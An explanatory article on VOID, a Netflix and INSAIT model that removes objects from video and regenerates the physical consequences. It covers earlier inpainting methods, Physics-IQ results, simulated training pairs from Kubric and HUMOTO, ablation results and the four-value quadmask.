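# VOID, Netflix's open AI model for removing objects from video

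## Video object removal before VOID

VOID (Video Object and Interaction Deletion) is a video-editing model that erases a chosen object from a clip and regenerates the rest of the scene as it would have unfolded without that object. Researchers at Netflix and at INSAIT, an AI institute of Sofia University in Bulgaria, released it in April 2026. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey et al., 2026) illustrates the task with a row of falling dominoes. If an editor removes the three middle blocks, the last block has to stay standing because nothing reaches it. Older inpainting tools erase the middle blocks and let the later ones topple anyway.

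Video object removal means editing a video so that a chosen object appears never to have been there. Film crews use it to remove stray microphones and crew members who walked into shot. An object can affect its surroundings in two ways. A photometric effect is a change to the light in the scene, such as a shadow or a reflection. A physical interaction is a change to the motion or position of other things, which the object causes by hitting, holding, blocking or supporting them. For example, a guitarist's shadow on the wall is a photometric effect, while holding the guitar is a physical interaction, so removing the guitarist leaves the guitar with nobody holding it. For years, the field dealt almost entirely with photometric effects.

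### Masks, noise and counterfactuals

Removal usually starts with a mask, which labels each pixel in each frame to specify how a model should treat it. The simplest mask has two values, one for the object and one for everything else. Users typically click on the object, and a segmentation model outlines it and tracks it through the clip, so they rarely have to draw the mask by hand. Video inpainting then fills the marked region of each frame with new content that fits its surroundings. For a long time, removal in practice meant only filling in that region.

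Most recent inpainters are diffusion models, which generate video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Zi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniMax-Remover*, set out a common version of the mathematics. An encoder compresses a training clip into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, $z_0$. The training program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

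$$z_t = t\,\epsilon + (1-t)\,z_0$$

At $t=1$ only noise is left, and at $t=0$ the clip is clean. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clip to the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step, called a denoising step, against the predicted direction. Fifty steps were common in early 2025. A decoder then turns the finished latent back into frames.

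Without further input, such a model can produce any plausible clip. Conditioning narrows the range by giving the network extra information at every step. For inpainting, the network receives compressed versions of the mask and the video with the object blanked out, and many systems add a text prompt. Many also run each step twice, with and without the condition, and exaggerate the difference to strengthen the condition's effect. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doubles the computation.

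A removal model's training loss compares its prediction with a target video and contains no term for gravity or contact. The model therefore learns to reproduce whatever its targets show after an object is removed, even if that is physically wrong. The correct target would be the counterfactual video, which is what the camera would have recorded had the object never been present. No such recording exists for an ordinary real clip. Researchers can film or computer-render a scene twice, with and without the object, or train on other data and hope the model generalizes.

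The missing recording also makes results hard to score, so the VOID paper uses vision-language models (VLMs) as judges. A VLM, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, takes images or video together with text and produces text. In VOID's tests, a VLM judge scores each edited video from 0 to 5 on six criteria, for a maximum of 30 points. VOID itself also uses a VLM to identify which parts of a scene a removal will affect.

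### Layers and borrowed pixels, 2021 to 2023

An inpainter that fills in only a person's outline leaves the person's shadow in the video. *Omnimatte* (Lu, Cole and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by splitting the video into layers. Each moving object gets its own layer, made of an opacity map and a colour image. The layer contains the object along with its shadow, its reflection and any dust or ripples it raises. The user supplies only a rough mask of the object, and an editor can then remove the object by leaving out its layer.

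Omnimatte uses correlation to decide which object each shadow belongs to. It trains a network from scratch on only the video being edited. The network receives one object's mask at a time and produces that object's layer, and all the layers stacked over the background must reproduce the original frame. Since the masks don't include shadows, each shadow has to go into an object's layer. A person's shadow is easier to predict from the person's mask, whose shape and movement it shares, than from the mask of a dog beside them. A penalty on opacity stops any single layer from reproducing the whole frame.

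Correlation can mislead the network, as in a clip of two people walking apart at a bus station, where it put a window reflection in the wrong person's layer because both walked at the same speed and the reflection was closer to that person. The method also assumes a static background, which it models as one flat canvas that shifts with the camera, and it cannot separate anything that stays still for the whole clip. It was also slow. *OmnimatteZero* (Samuel, Levy and colleagues, 2025) puts the first methods of this kind at 3 to 8.5 hours of computing per video.

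In a tennis clip, Lu and colleagues masked only the player, but Omnimatte automatically included the racket in the player's layer. This is useful for cutting the player out and pasting them elsewhere. But an editor who removes the player also removes the racket, which would most likely be on the ground if the player weren't there.

*ProPainter* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, concentrates on filling the hole left by the removed object, which is marked by a mask. Background hidden behind a walking person in one frame is often visible in another, so the program can copy it across. It does this with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. A dedicated network first fills in the missing flow where the object was. The program then copies a pixel along the completed flow if its destination is inside the mask, its source in the neighbouring frame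 is outside the mask, and the forward and backward flows roughly cancel out. Filled pixels count as known, so the program can copy them to further frames. A transformer, a network that relates distant patches of video to one another, refines the result and fills what is left.

ProPainter changes nothing outside the mask. If the mask leaves out the shadow, the shadow stays.

### Diffusion models take over, 2024 and 2025

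*Generative Omnimatte* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combined Omnimatte's layers with Lumiere, a large text-to-video model from Google. Lee and colleagues first examined what Lumiere had already learned from ordinary video. They looked at its attention weights, which set how much one patch of a frame draws on another when the network computes its output. Patches in a shadow drew noticeably on the object that cast it. Because Lumiere made this link before any training on removal, they reasoned that a small set of examples would be enough to bring it out.

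The removal model Casper was trained on a small dataset: 31 scenes that earlier omnimatte methods had separated well, 15 web videos from fixed cameras in which objects enter or leave the frame, 569 scenes made with the simulation and rendering toolkit Kubric, and 1,024 clips into which the researchers had pasted a cut-out object. Casper received the whole video with the object still in it, because the object's appearance helped to identify its effects. It also received a three-value mask, called a trimask, that permitted changes outside the object. It could remove soft shadows, glossy reflections and splashing water against moving backgrounds. Casper worked at 224 by 128 pixels before upscaling and took 256 denoising steps, or about 12 minutes for 80 frames.

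*DiffuEraser*, by Li, Xue and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), still treats object removal as filling a masked hole. It divides the missing pixels into known ones, which appear in some other frame, and unknown ones, which appear in no frame. ProPainter fills known pixels well but produces blurry results when a large mask leaves many unknown. DiffuEraser therefore runs ProPainter first, converts the result back into noise, and uses that as the starting point for a diffusion model based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. This keeps the diffusion model from filling the hole with random texture or unwanted objects. Li and colleagues trained it on about 3.2 million ordinary clips, covering parts of them with randomly moving masks and using the original clips as the targets.

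MiniMax-Remover, by Zi and colleagues, also focuses on preventing unwanted objects in the output. When a mask fits an object tightly, a model can infer the object from the mask's shape and learn to redraw it. The researchers therefore laid masks from other videos over each training clip and again used the untouched clip as the target, so that the shape of the hole gave no useful information about its contents. They also dropped text prompts because they considered words unnecessary or ambiguous once a mask marks the object. In a later stage of training, they searched for "bad noise", starting noise that makes the model bring the object back, and trained the model to remove the object even from that noise. As targets for this stage, they used 10,000 of the model's own outputs, selected by hand from 17,000. MiniMax-Remover needs as few as six denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance.

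An ordinary clip with a borrowed mask doesn't show a shadow disappearing along with the object that casts it. For *ROSE*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2025) made videos that do. They prepared 450 scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine, and rendered every shot twice, once with the object visible and once with it hidden. The camera follows the same scripted path both times, so the two videos match frame by frame. The 16,678 pairs, each six seconds long, cover shadows, mirrors, light sources, translucent objects and reflections in surfaces such as water. ROSE also takes the complete video as input. A small additional network has to predict which pixels differ between the two renderings, which steers the model towards effects far from the object.

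Miao and colleagues compared ROSE with ProPainter on a rendered test set using PSNR, which measures how closely a video matches the correct one pixel by pixel (higher is better). ROSE scored 6.6 decibels higher when the removed object was a light source and 6.2 higher when a mirror reflected it. For reflections in surfaces such as water, its lead was only 0.8 decibels, and ProPainter scored slightly better on the two other measures they reported. The test videos are synthetic, like ROSE's training data, which presumably gives ROSE an advantage.

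In July 2025, a month before ROSE, Runway (2025) released Aleph, a commercial editor that works without a mask. The user gives it a clip and describes the change in words. Aleph can add, remove and transform objects, show the scene from another angle, or alter style and lighting. Users can also describe the physical effects they want, as Motamed and colleagues did when they compared Aleph with VOID, using prompts such as "remove the person and ensure the held object falls naturally". The user then has to work out what would have happened and put it into words, which is easy enough for one falling guitar, but a sentence is hardly enough to describe a pile-up among several objects.

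### Early 2026: no pairs at all, or sixty thousand

The two removal methods that appeared just before VOID took opposite approaches to training data. *Object-WIPER* (Kushwaha, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing text-to-video model without further training. The user supplies a mask of an object, such as a duck, and words for the duck and its reflection. The model's attention weights connect words to patches of the frame, and the patches that respond most strongly form a first map of the duck and its reflection. The program then fills gaps in the map by adding patches that attend mostly to those already on it.

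It then runs the video model backwards, from the clip to the noise that would have generated it, and replaces the noise in the mapped region with fresh noise. When it runs the model forward again, it copies stored background values from the original video, so everything outside the mapped region stays much the same. OmnimatteZero had already removed objects without training, at 0.04 seconds per frame. Kushwaha and colleagues object that OmnimatteZero finds effects from the object's mask alone and depends on a point tracker, which can lose its points when something moves fast. The practical motive, according to Adobe Research's summary for lay readers, *Object-WIPER*, is that cleaning up a moving shadow manually takes hours of frame-by-frame work.

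Kushwaha and colleagues also found a flaw in the field's usual metrics. A program that returns the input almost unchanged, with the object still in it, scores very well on background similarity and general video quality. Their replacement, TokSim, compares the model's internal features. It gives a higher score when the filled region differs from the original object, matches its surroundings and stays steady from one frame to the next. TokSim can therefore detect an object left in place, but not a guitar left hanging in the air, because no part of the score depends on how the rest of the scene moves.

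*EffectErase* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) introduced the largest collection of pairs so far, with 60,000 pairs totaling 145 hours of video. The team filmed some with fixed cameras in 293 real scenes, first with the object and then without it, keeping everything else the same. They rendered the others in Blender from more than 150 3D scenes. A scene with several objects yields many pairs, because each object can be present in both videos, absent from both, or present only in the first. Excluding the combinations that remove nothing leaves $3^n - 2^n$ pairs for $n$ objects and one camera, or 19 pairs for three objects.

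EffectErase learns to insert objects as well as remove them. Both tasks change the same pixels, so they should agree on the affected region, and a term in the loss pulls both towards the measured difference between the paired videos. ROSE recorded only whether each pixel changed, whereas Fu and colleagues record how much it changed, which preserves information about faint shadows and small shifts in lighting. They also criticize ROSE for moving only the camera and not the objects, although Miao and colleagues describe the objects in ROSE as a mix of static and dynamic.

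Besides occlusion, shadow, lighting and reflection, the EffectErase pairs include deformation, the most interesting addition for the question of physics. The object pushes a curtain, a net or a patch of grass out of shape, and the material should return to its original shape once the object is removed.

### Why the guitar stays in the air

A curtain is close to the limit of what these methods can handle. When the removed object pushed, held or blocked something, the rest of the scene still behaves as if the object were there. Motamed and colleagues tried ProPainter, Generative Omnimatte and Aleph on such clips. The failures they show include a pillow that stays squashed after the kettlebell on it is removed, and paint that still appears without a roller.

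The VOID paper attributes earlier models' failures to their training data. According to the paper, existing pairs "focus mostly on photometric effects such as shadows" and contain no examples in which removing one object changes the course of another. Published descriptions of the data support this, most clearly for the Kubric portion of Generative Omnimatte's training set. Kubric can simulate physics, so Lee and colleagues could have rerun each scene without the object. Instead, they made the object transparent, and they state that the targets preserve "the physical interactions and motion of the remaining scene elements". If the object knocks a ball aside in the original video, the ball still swerves in the target, and training pushes Casper to reproduce the swerve. This was sensible for their purpose, since they wanted layers that add up to the original video, but the targets don't show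 what would have happened if the object had been absent.

ROSE's pairs also keep the other objects' motion unchanged, because switching off an object's visibility doesn't affect the scripted movements of the rest. In the filmed half of the EffectErase data, everything but the object is deliberately held constant. In the rendered half, the researchers set the objects' movements by hand, so removing one object presumably leaves the others' paths unchanged. The targets for DiffuEraser and for the first stage of MiniMax-Remover are the input clips themselves, with all their motion.

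Omnimatte, ProPainter and Object-WIPER had no training pairs, but like the methods that did, they take the motion of whatever remains from the input video. This follows from their design. Omnimatte's layers have to reconstruct the original frames, ProPainter leaves everything outside the mask unchanged, and Object-WIPER copies the background from its source.

For photometric effects such as shadows, the input video is the best possible guide to the output, because a floor moves the same way with or without a shadow on it. It is the wrong guide for the guitar, which stays at chest height in every frame of the input but has to fall in the correct edit. Deformation lies somewhere between. Omnimatte could already assign the sag of a trampoline to the person jumping on it, and EffectErase straightens curtains, but neither method has to invent a trajectory, because the right answer in such cases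 is mostly an object at rest in its usual shape.

This account explains Aleph's failures less well. Aleph is a general editor, and it produced implausible scenes even though the prompts described what should happen after the removal. Motamed and colleagues attribute this to the video generators themselves, which they think often lack the physical intuition to determine what should follow. If they are right, better pairs would solve only part of the problem.

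### Realistic video, wrong physics

The evidence for that view comes largely from an earlier study with the same first author, Saman Motamed, who worked on it at Google DeepMind. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 small experiments, such as dropping weights on pillows, pouring liquids and lowering a burning match into water. The team staged each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those if it accepts just a still image, and has to produce the remaining five. Most generators also receive a written description that does not reveal the outcome. In one experiment, a chain of dominoes should stop at a rubber duck placed in the middle. The VOID paper opens with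 nearly the same example.

Four measures compare the generated seconds with the real ones: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how much the pixels differ. The movement measures are overlap ratios. The simplest is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where either does. Two real takes of the same experiment never match perfectly, so a score of 100 means matching the real video as closely as a second real take does. On the simplest measure, real takes overlap by 0.678, and the best of the generators, Google's VideoPoet, reached 0.204. VideoPoet's overall score was 29.5 out of 100, and OpenAI's Sora came last of the eight models with 10.0.

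Removing an object from a clip differs from continuing the clip. A remover can use the entire video, which contains a great deal of information about the objects and the room but also shows the wrong motion throughout. In Physics-IQ, the input contains nothing misleading, yet the models still got the physics wrong. The eight models tested did not include CogVideoX, the generator VOID is built on, or Wan 2.1, the base for ROSE, MiniMax-Remover and EffectErase, so the result is only suggestive for those two.

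Motamed and colleagues measured realism separately. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip of the same experiment and asked it to pick out the generated one. It identified Sora's clips 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sora's clips were therefore the most convincing, though its physics score was the worst. Across all eight models, realism and physics showed no significant correlation ($p = 0.249$), but eight models are too few to settle whether the two are related. Sora also lost marks for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error. Some individual clips show clearer physical errors. In one by another model, Runway Gen 3, each frame looked real on its own, but when the burning match touched the water, a candle appeared there and the match lit it.

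In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in the benchmark and revised 57.6% of its samples, with two of its original authors as advisers. More than a third of the prompts were unclear or incorrect, and nearly 30% of the videos contained movement that was unrelated to the experiment but counted towards the score. One original prompt described a stationary rubber duck on a table, and the video model Wan 2.2 generated a hand reaching in and handling it. When the prompt was revised to state that the scene contained only the described set-up, the duck remained still.

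The corrected test moderately changed the ranking of six newer generators. The correlation between their old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 would mean no change. Sora 2 gained the most, chiefly because the better prompts reduced its unwanted camera movement. The order of the models in the 2025 study therefore deserves little weight. The large gap it found between generated and real video is more reliable, because clearer prompts raised the scores of five of the six newer models, while removing the stray movement lowered the scores of all six. These faults alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the best generator of 2025 scored seventy points below a second real take.

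## Training on simulated scenes with and without the object

In the training pairs of earlier removal models, everything that stayed in the scene moved just as it had before the removal. VOID needed pairs in which the motion changes too. Motamed and colleagues define the task as follows. The input is a video $\mathbf{V}=\{I_t\}_{t=1}^{T}$, where $I_t$ is frame number $t$, together with a mask $\mathbf{M}_o=\{m_t\}_{t=1}^{T}$ that marks the object to remove, $O$, in each frame. $O$ can be several objects at once. The model is a function $f$ that produces the counterfactual video $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$:

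$$\hat{\mathbf{V}} = f(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{M}_o)$$

The function has to erase $O$, regenerate whatever $O$ affected and preserve everything else. ProPainter already erases objects and preserves the rest of the video. Regenerating the affected parts is harder, because they may be far from $O$ and may end up in places that were empty throughout the input. To learn this, a network needs many pairs of $\mathbf{V}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$.

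### Why a second take is not enough

Such pairs can be made for still photographs, but they are expensive. For *ObjectDrop*, Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had professional photographers shoot a scene from a tripod, remove one object and shoot it again. Everything else, including the light, had to stay the same. The team collected 2,500 pairs and attributed the small number to cost. The photographers also couldn't remove objects that were very large, heavy or far away. Still, the pairs were enough to train a model that could remove even buildings.

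Filming a video both with and without an object would require everything that moves to move the same way twice. The benchmark *PROVE* (2026) filmed scenes with a fixed camera, removed the object and immediately filmed again, and still had to check for imperfect pairs. Collisions are harder to repeat, since a slightly different throw can send a ball somewhere else. Even the staged Physics-IQ experiments never came out exactly the same twice. A model trained on such takes would learn chance differences between the throws along with the effect of the removal. A second take of the guitarist hardly makes sense, because the guitar would have to start at chest height with nobody holding it.

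Footage shot on a tripod also has no camera movement. The *PROVE* team and Fu and colleagues both add it afterwards by sliding and resizing a crop of the filmed frame. This imitates a pan, a zoom or a shaky hand, but it can't make near objects shift against far ones, as they do when a camera moves through a room.

INSAIT attributes the use of simulated scenes to the scarcity of real training data. Winter and colleagues write a photograph as $X = G_{physics}(O, S)$, where $O$ is the object, $S$ is the rest of the scene, and $G_{physics}$ is the process that turns both into an image. The photograph without the object is then $G_{physics}(\varnothing, S)$. They can't compute this for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows the object and the scene exactly. A simulation program has an exact description of both, so it can delete $O$ and run the simulation again. For video, $S$ has to include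 each object's starting position, speed and mass, and $G_{physics}$ has to include the laws of motion as well as those of light.

### Kubric: the same collision, run again

VOID's pairs come from two sources that predate the project. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source library that connects the physics engine PyBullet to the 3D program Blender. A typical Kubric script sets gravity and a camera, places objects at random without overlap, and gives each one a random velocity. PyBullet calculates how the objects fall and collide. Blender then renders the frames by ray tracing, which reproduces soft shadows and reflections by following light around the scene.

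To make a pair, Motamed and colleagues first simulate several objects and render the result as $\mathbf{V}$. They then delete one or more of the objects, $O$, reset the others to their original positions and speeds, and run the physics engine again to produce $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$. Until $O$ first touches something, the two videos should differ only by $O$ and its shadows or reflections. After that, the other objects' trajectories can differ too.

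The researchers made about 1,900 pairs in this way. In their published script, objects fly at a target, and deleting them changes what happens to the target. The objects come from Google Scanned Objects, a collection of about 1,000 household items scanned in 3D. Each has a detailed surface for the renderer and a separate shape for computing collisions. The Kubric scenes in Generative Omnimatte's training set lack the second run of the physics.

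### HUMOTO: the person disappears and the mug falls

Kubric scenes contain no people, but a large share of real removals involve a person holding something. For these, Motamed and colleagues used motion capture, which records a performer's movements as 3D data. *HUMOTO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 736 sequences of everyday activity, totaling 7,875 seconds, with 63 objects ranging from utensils to furniture. The performer wore a sensor suit and gloves while two depth cameras tracked the objects. A language model wrote the scripts so that the performer's actions had a purpose, such as opening a drawer to get something out, instead of being isolated gestures.

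Professional artists modelled the objects and cleaned up the recorded motion, and a separate team checked it. The quality of contact matters for VOID. If the hand in the data floats beside the mug, the input doesn't really show a person holding a mug. If the hand or the mug sinks into another surface, a physics engine may throw the two apart when it takes over. Lu and colleagues measured an average penetration of 0.0068 cm, against about 0.06 cm in the older datasets BEHAVE and OMOMO. They also loaded scenes into PyBullet and found that objects shifted far less than in ParaHome, another dataset of people at home. They suggested rendering scenes with and without something in them to capture shadows and reflections, and Motamed and colleagues added gravity to this approach.

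The pipeline first transfers a recorded sequence to Remy or Sophie, two characters from Adobe's Mixamo library. Blender renders the scene with the character to produce $\mathbf{V}$. The script then deletes the character, turns on physics simulation for the objects and renders the scene again to produce $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$. It also writes a mask video that marks the removed and affected regions. The example command in the repository produces five-second clips (60 frames at 12 frames per second).

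The repository includes a hand-written file that lists which objects in each sequence are static and which can move. For example, if a person leaning on a table with a mug in hand is removed, the table should stay put and the mug should drop. The physics engine calculates the mug's path, but only after a person has specified that the mug can move and the table can't. A wrong entry would train the model on an incorrect outcome that looks as realistic as the correct ones.

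The researchers made about 4,500 HUMOTO pairs, roughly six per recorded sequence if they used every sequence. They randomized the textures of the objects, the back wall and the person. In both datasets, they also randomized the camera's path and zoom so that the model could learn to separate an object's effects from camera movement. The two datasets total about 6,400 pairs, around a tenth of the number in EffectErase. Netflix released the code that generates the pairs but not the pairs, for licensing reasons.

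### A collision and a fall in numbers

A made-up example shows how far apart the two videos in a pair can be. A ball of 1 kg slides without friction at 2 m/s and hits an equal ball at rest, head-on, and no energy is lost. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds afterwards, conservation of momentum and energy require

$$v_1 + v_2 = 2, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 4.$$

The first ball stops and the second leaves at 2 m/s. (The equations also allow $v_1=2$ and $v_2=0$, which describes a miss.) If the script deletes the second ball and reruns the scene, nothing stops the first ball, so 12 frames (one second) after the moment of the original collision, it is 2 m beyond the point where it stopped in the original. If the script deletes the first ball instead, the second never moves.

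For the HUMOTO case, take an object that a person holds 1 m above the floor. Without the person it falls from rest and lands after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1}{9.81}} \approx 0.45 \text{ seconds},$$

which is 5.4 frames at 12 frames per second. The table follows both examples and ignores any bounce.

| Frames after contact or release | First ball past the contact point, in $\mathbf{V}$ | First ball past the contact point, in $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$ | Height of held object, in $\mathbf{V}$ | Height of held object, in $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$ |
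|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0 m | 0.17 m | 1.00 m | 0.97 m |
| 3 | 0 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.69 m |
| 5 | 0 m | 0.83 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m |
| 6 | 0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0 m |
| 12 | 0 m | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 0 m |

If the data had followed Generative Omnimatte's method, the target would have repeated the values for $\mathbf{V}$, showing a ball that stops with nothing in its way and a mug that hangs in the air.

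If the fall starts at the beginning of a five-second clip, the object is on the floor for about nine-tenths of the target video. A model could therefore match most of the frames by putting the object in the right resting place, and the result would look plausible to most viewers even if the speed of the fall was wrong.

The collision is a fairly easy case because the correct answer depends only on the first ball's speed, which is visible in the input. If there were a third ball further along the same line, the first ball would hit it once the second was removed, and the result would depend on the balls' weight and bounciness, which the input may not show. A simulator has exact values for both and produces one outcome. For a real clip, several outcomes can fit everything the camera recorded, and a model can at best generate one of them.

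The pairs also define what "without the object" means. In VOID's data, the scene starts as it was, minus the removed object, and its motion is simulated from there. With the guitarist removed, the guitar therefore starts in mid-air and falls. The fall is physically correct, but the starting position would not ordinarily occur. Had the guitarist never been there, the guitar would presumably have been on a stand or in its case. An editor who wants that version wants something different from what VOID learned to produce.

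### Two sources are better than one

Motamed and colleagues tested what each source contributes by training versions of VOID on less data. One version used 1,200 Kubric pairs, another used 1,200 HUMOTO pairs, and a third used 600 of each. Gemini 3 Pro scored each version's edits of 75 real videos. The table gives the total score out of 30 and the scores for two of the six criteria, each out of 5.

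| Training data | Interaction and physics | Background and artifacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Kubric pairs | 2.63 | 2.33 | 20.36 |
| 1,200 HUMOTO pairs | 2.50 | 2.36 | 20.12 |
| 600 of each | 3.04 | 2.31 | 21.93 |
| Full data, about 6,400 pairs | 3.66 | 4.10 | 26.12 |

With datasets of the same size, the mixture beat Kubric alone by 1.57 points and HUMOTO alone by 1.81. The researchers conclude that variety helps even when the amount of data stays the same, and the physics scores support this. The 0.24-point gap between the two single sources is too small to be strong evidence that one is better, because the paper reports no repeated training runs.

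Training on the full data instead of the mixed 1,200 pairs added another 4.19 points, with 1.79 coming from the background score and only 0.62 from physics. So the extra simulated data mostly made the picture cleaner, while 600 pairs from each source had already produced a good part of the improvement in physics.

Generative Omnimatte, whose released weights VOID starts from, scored 24.34 overall from the same judge on the same videos, with 2.30 for physics and 3.81 for background. All three small-data versions beat it on physics but did much worse overall. It looks as though training on a little simulated data improved the model's physics but made its backgrounds worse, and training on the full set fixed the backgrounds. Motamed and colleagues don't explain the drop. The artificial look of the renderings can't be the whole reason, because the full data is just as artificial.

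Simulated scenes had already helped with shadows and reflections. When Lee and colleagues added their Kubric scenes to the training set of Generative Omnimatte, its PSNR on test videos rose from 36.97 to 38.36 decibels, by far the largest gain from any addition. But half of the ten test scenes were also Kubric scenes, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on real footage. VOID's ablation is stronger evidence because all 75 of its test videos are real.

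### What the simulations leave out

Kubric simulates rigid bodies. PyBullet can also simulate soft bodies, jointed characters and various constraints, but Greff and colleagues note that Kubric didn't support them as of 2022. HUMOTO adds objects with moving parts, but its scenes still show a person handling solid household objects. Neither source includes simulated fluids, so the pairs don't teach the model what happens to a stream of water when the jug disappears. The pairs also don't show a pillow recovering its shape, but the model has to generate this for one of the sample clips in VOID's repository, in which a kettlebell is removed from a pillow.

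The training pairs also lack people who react to a removal. In the HUMOTO pairs, the person is always what gets removed, and the dataset has only one performer, so no target video contains a person. If an editor removes one of two people playing catch, the other should probably stop reaching for the ball. The laws of motion don't determine what that person would do instead, and VOID was trained on no examples of such reactions.

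An outside developer has tried to fill some of the mechanical gaps in VOID's training data. *VOID-Compatible Quadmask Counterfactual Video Dataset* (Ata, 2026) contains 200 pairs simulated in the Unity game engine, including seesaws, chains and a Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that passes a knock from one end to the other. According to Ata's comparison, VOID's own data has no jointed mechanisms of this kind. The dataset is a small prototype, and like Kubric it includes only solid objects.

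VOID can handle some effects that are missing from its training data. Motamed and colleagues show a balloon that floats upwards after VOID removes the bear holding it, and a blender that stays off after VOID removes the children who switch it on. The training pairs contain no floating objects or electrical devices. The researchers credit the knowledge of the underlying video generator and of the VLM that marks the affected regions. That explanation is reasonable, but it is unclear how much the VLM helped by marking where the balloon should go. The paper also shows only selected examples and gives no success rate for unfamiliar effects beyond the word "frequently".

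*Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (2025) notes that viewers can easily tell rendered footage from real video, that the supply of 3D models limits how varied the footage can be, and that simulated video obeys real physics only if whoever sets it up chooses the right parameters. Motamed and colleagues acknowledge gaps between VOID's training scenes and real clips, most visibly when the camera is at an unusual angle or too close to the object. Randomizing the camera evidently didn't cover every shot a filmmaker might use. The researchers also list short clips and limited resolution among VOID's weaknesses, and suggest looking beyond rendering engines for better data.

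Two benchmarks from later in 2026 use video models to generate pairs of clips with and without an object. For part of its data, *BeyondMasks* (2026) used Google's Veo 3 to generate 90 empty scenes and then insert an object into each. The background otherwise stays the same, so these pairs cover shadows and reflections but can't show one object changing another's course. *VOR-Bench* (2026) erases the object from the first and last frames of a real clip and uses a version of Wan 2.1 to generate the frames in between. According to the paper, this gives more natural motion than rendered data and isn't limited to rigid objects. But the last frame comes from an image editor, which doesn't simulate where a dropped guitar would come to rest, so the guitar is still in the air at the end of the clip unless the editor moves it to the floor.

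## The mask that marks what may change

VOID learns from the training pairs how things move once an object is removed. For each new clip, it also needs a mask that marks the object to remove and the places its removal will affect. Motamed and colleagues developed this mask from the trimask in Generative Omnimatte.

### What the trimask leaves open

A two-value mask for removing a person leaves their shadow among the pixels to keep, so Lee and colleagues added a third value. Their trimask marks objects to remove as 0, objects to preserve as 1, and the background as 0.5, since it may contain effects of either kind of object.

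Generative Omnimatte introduced the three-value mask, or trimask, for splitting a clip into layers. For a clip with $N$ objects, its removal model, Casper, runs $N+1$ times from the same starting noise. One run removes every object and leaves only the background. Each of the others keeps one object, along with its shadow or reflection, and removes the other objects. Models trained with two-value masks sometimes removed things they should have kept, such as an umbrella.

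Casper could still alter parts of the background unrelated to the object, such as the details of some waves in one clip. For such cases, Lee and colleagues let the user paint a rough area to preserve and merge it into the trimask.

Motamed and colleagues criticize the trimask for giving the middle value to almost the entire frame. A network trained on such masks learns that it usually has to change only a small part of the grey area, and the mask doesn't show which part. This matters little for a shadow, which is visible in the input. But the floor under a held guitar looks ordinary, and the trimask doesn't mark it as the place where the guitar will land.

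The trimask also has no value for a pixel that belongs both to the removed object and to an affected region. In the paper's example, a boy is catching a ball. Once an editor removes the boy, the ball should carry on and fall to the ground, and its new path crosses the area where his upper body was. If that area is black because it was part of the boy, the mask doesn't distinguish it from his legs, where the network only has to paint background. Making it grey marks the change caused by the ball's new path, but the area is then no longer marked as part of the boy.

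### Four values from two masks

VOID's quadmask solves this by combining two separate masks. $\mathbf{M}_o$ marks the object to remove and $\mathbf{M}_a$ marks the affected region. A pixel can be inside or outside each of them, which makes four combinations:

$$
\mathbf{M}_q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in } \mathbf{M}_o \text{ only: remove} \\ 63 & \text{in both: overlap} \\ 127 & \text{in } \mathbf{M}_a \text{ only: affected} \\ 255 & \text{in neither: keep} \end{cases}
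$$

The numbers are brightness levels, from black to white, so a quadmask is a greyscale video that runs alongside the clip. The boy's upper body gets 63 while the ball passes through it, and the rest of him gets 0.

The affected region is itself a combination:

$$\mathbf{M}_a = \mathbf{M}_a^{\text{orig}} \lor \mathbf{M}_a^{\text{count}}$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or". $\mathbf{M}_a^{\text{orig}}$ covers the affected objects where they are in the input video, and $\mathbf{M}_a^{\text{count}}$ covers where they would be in the counterfactual video. VOID needs both masks because the guitar has to disappear from chest height and appear further down.

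Take a cup standing on an open palm above a table, and suppose that an editor removes the hand and forearm. Divide the frame into four rows and four columns. In the input, the cup stays in cell B1, the palm is under it in B2, and the forearm fills C2 and D2. Row 3 is empty air and row 4 is the table. Ignore shadows, and let each thing fill its cell exactly. In an early frame, when the cup should have fallen by one cell, the quadmask looks like this:

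| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 255 | 127 | 255 | 255 |
| Row 2 | 255 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Row 4 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

B1 is affected because it contains the cup in the input and should now be empty. B2 is an overlap: it contains the palm in the input and the falling cup in the target. A few frames later, the cup should be standing on the table:

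| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 255 | 127 | 255 | 255 |
| Row 2 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 255 | 127 | 255 | 255 |
| Row 4 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

B1 keeps its label because the input still shows the cup there. B2 now contains only the palm, and B3 has become affected. A mask with only "remove" and "may change" labels would be the same in both frames, with 0 in the three hand and forearm cells and grey in the other thirteen.

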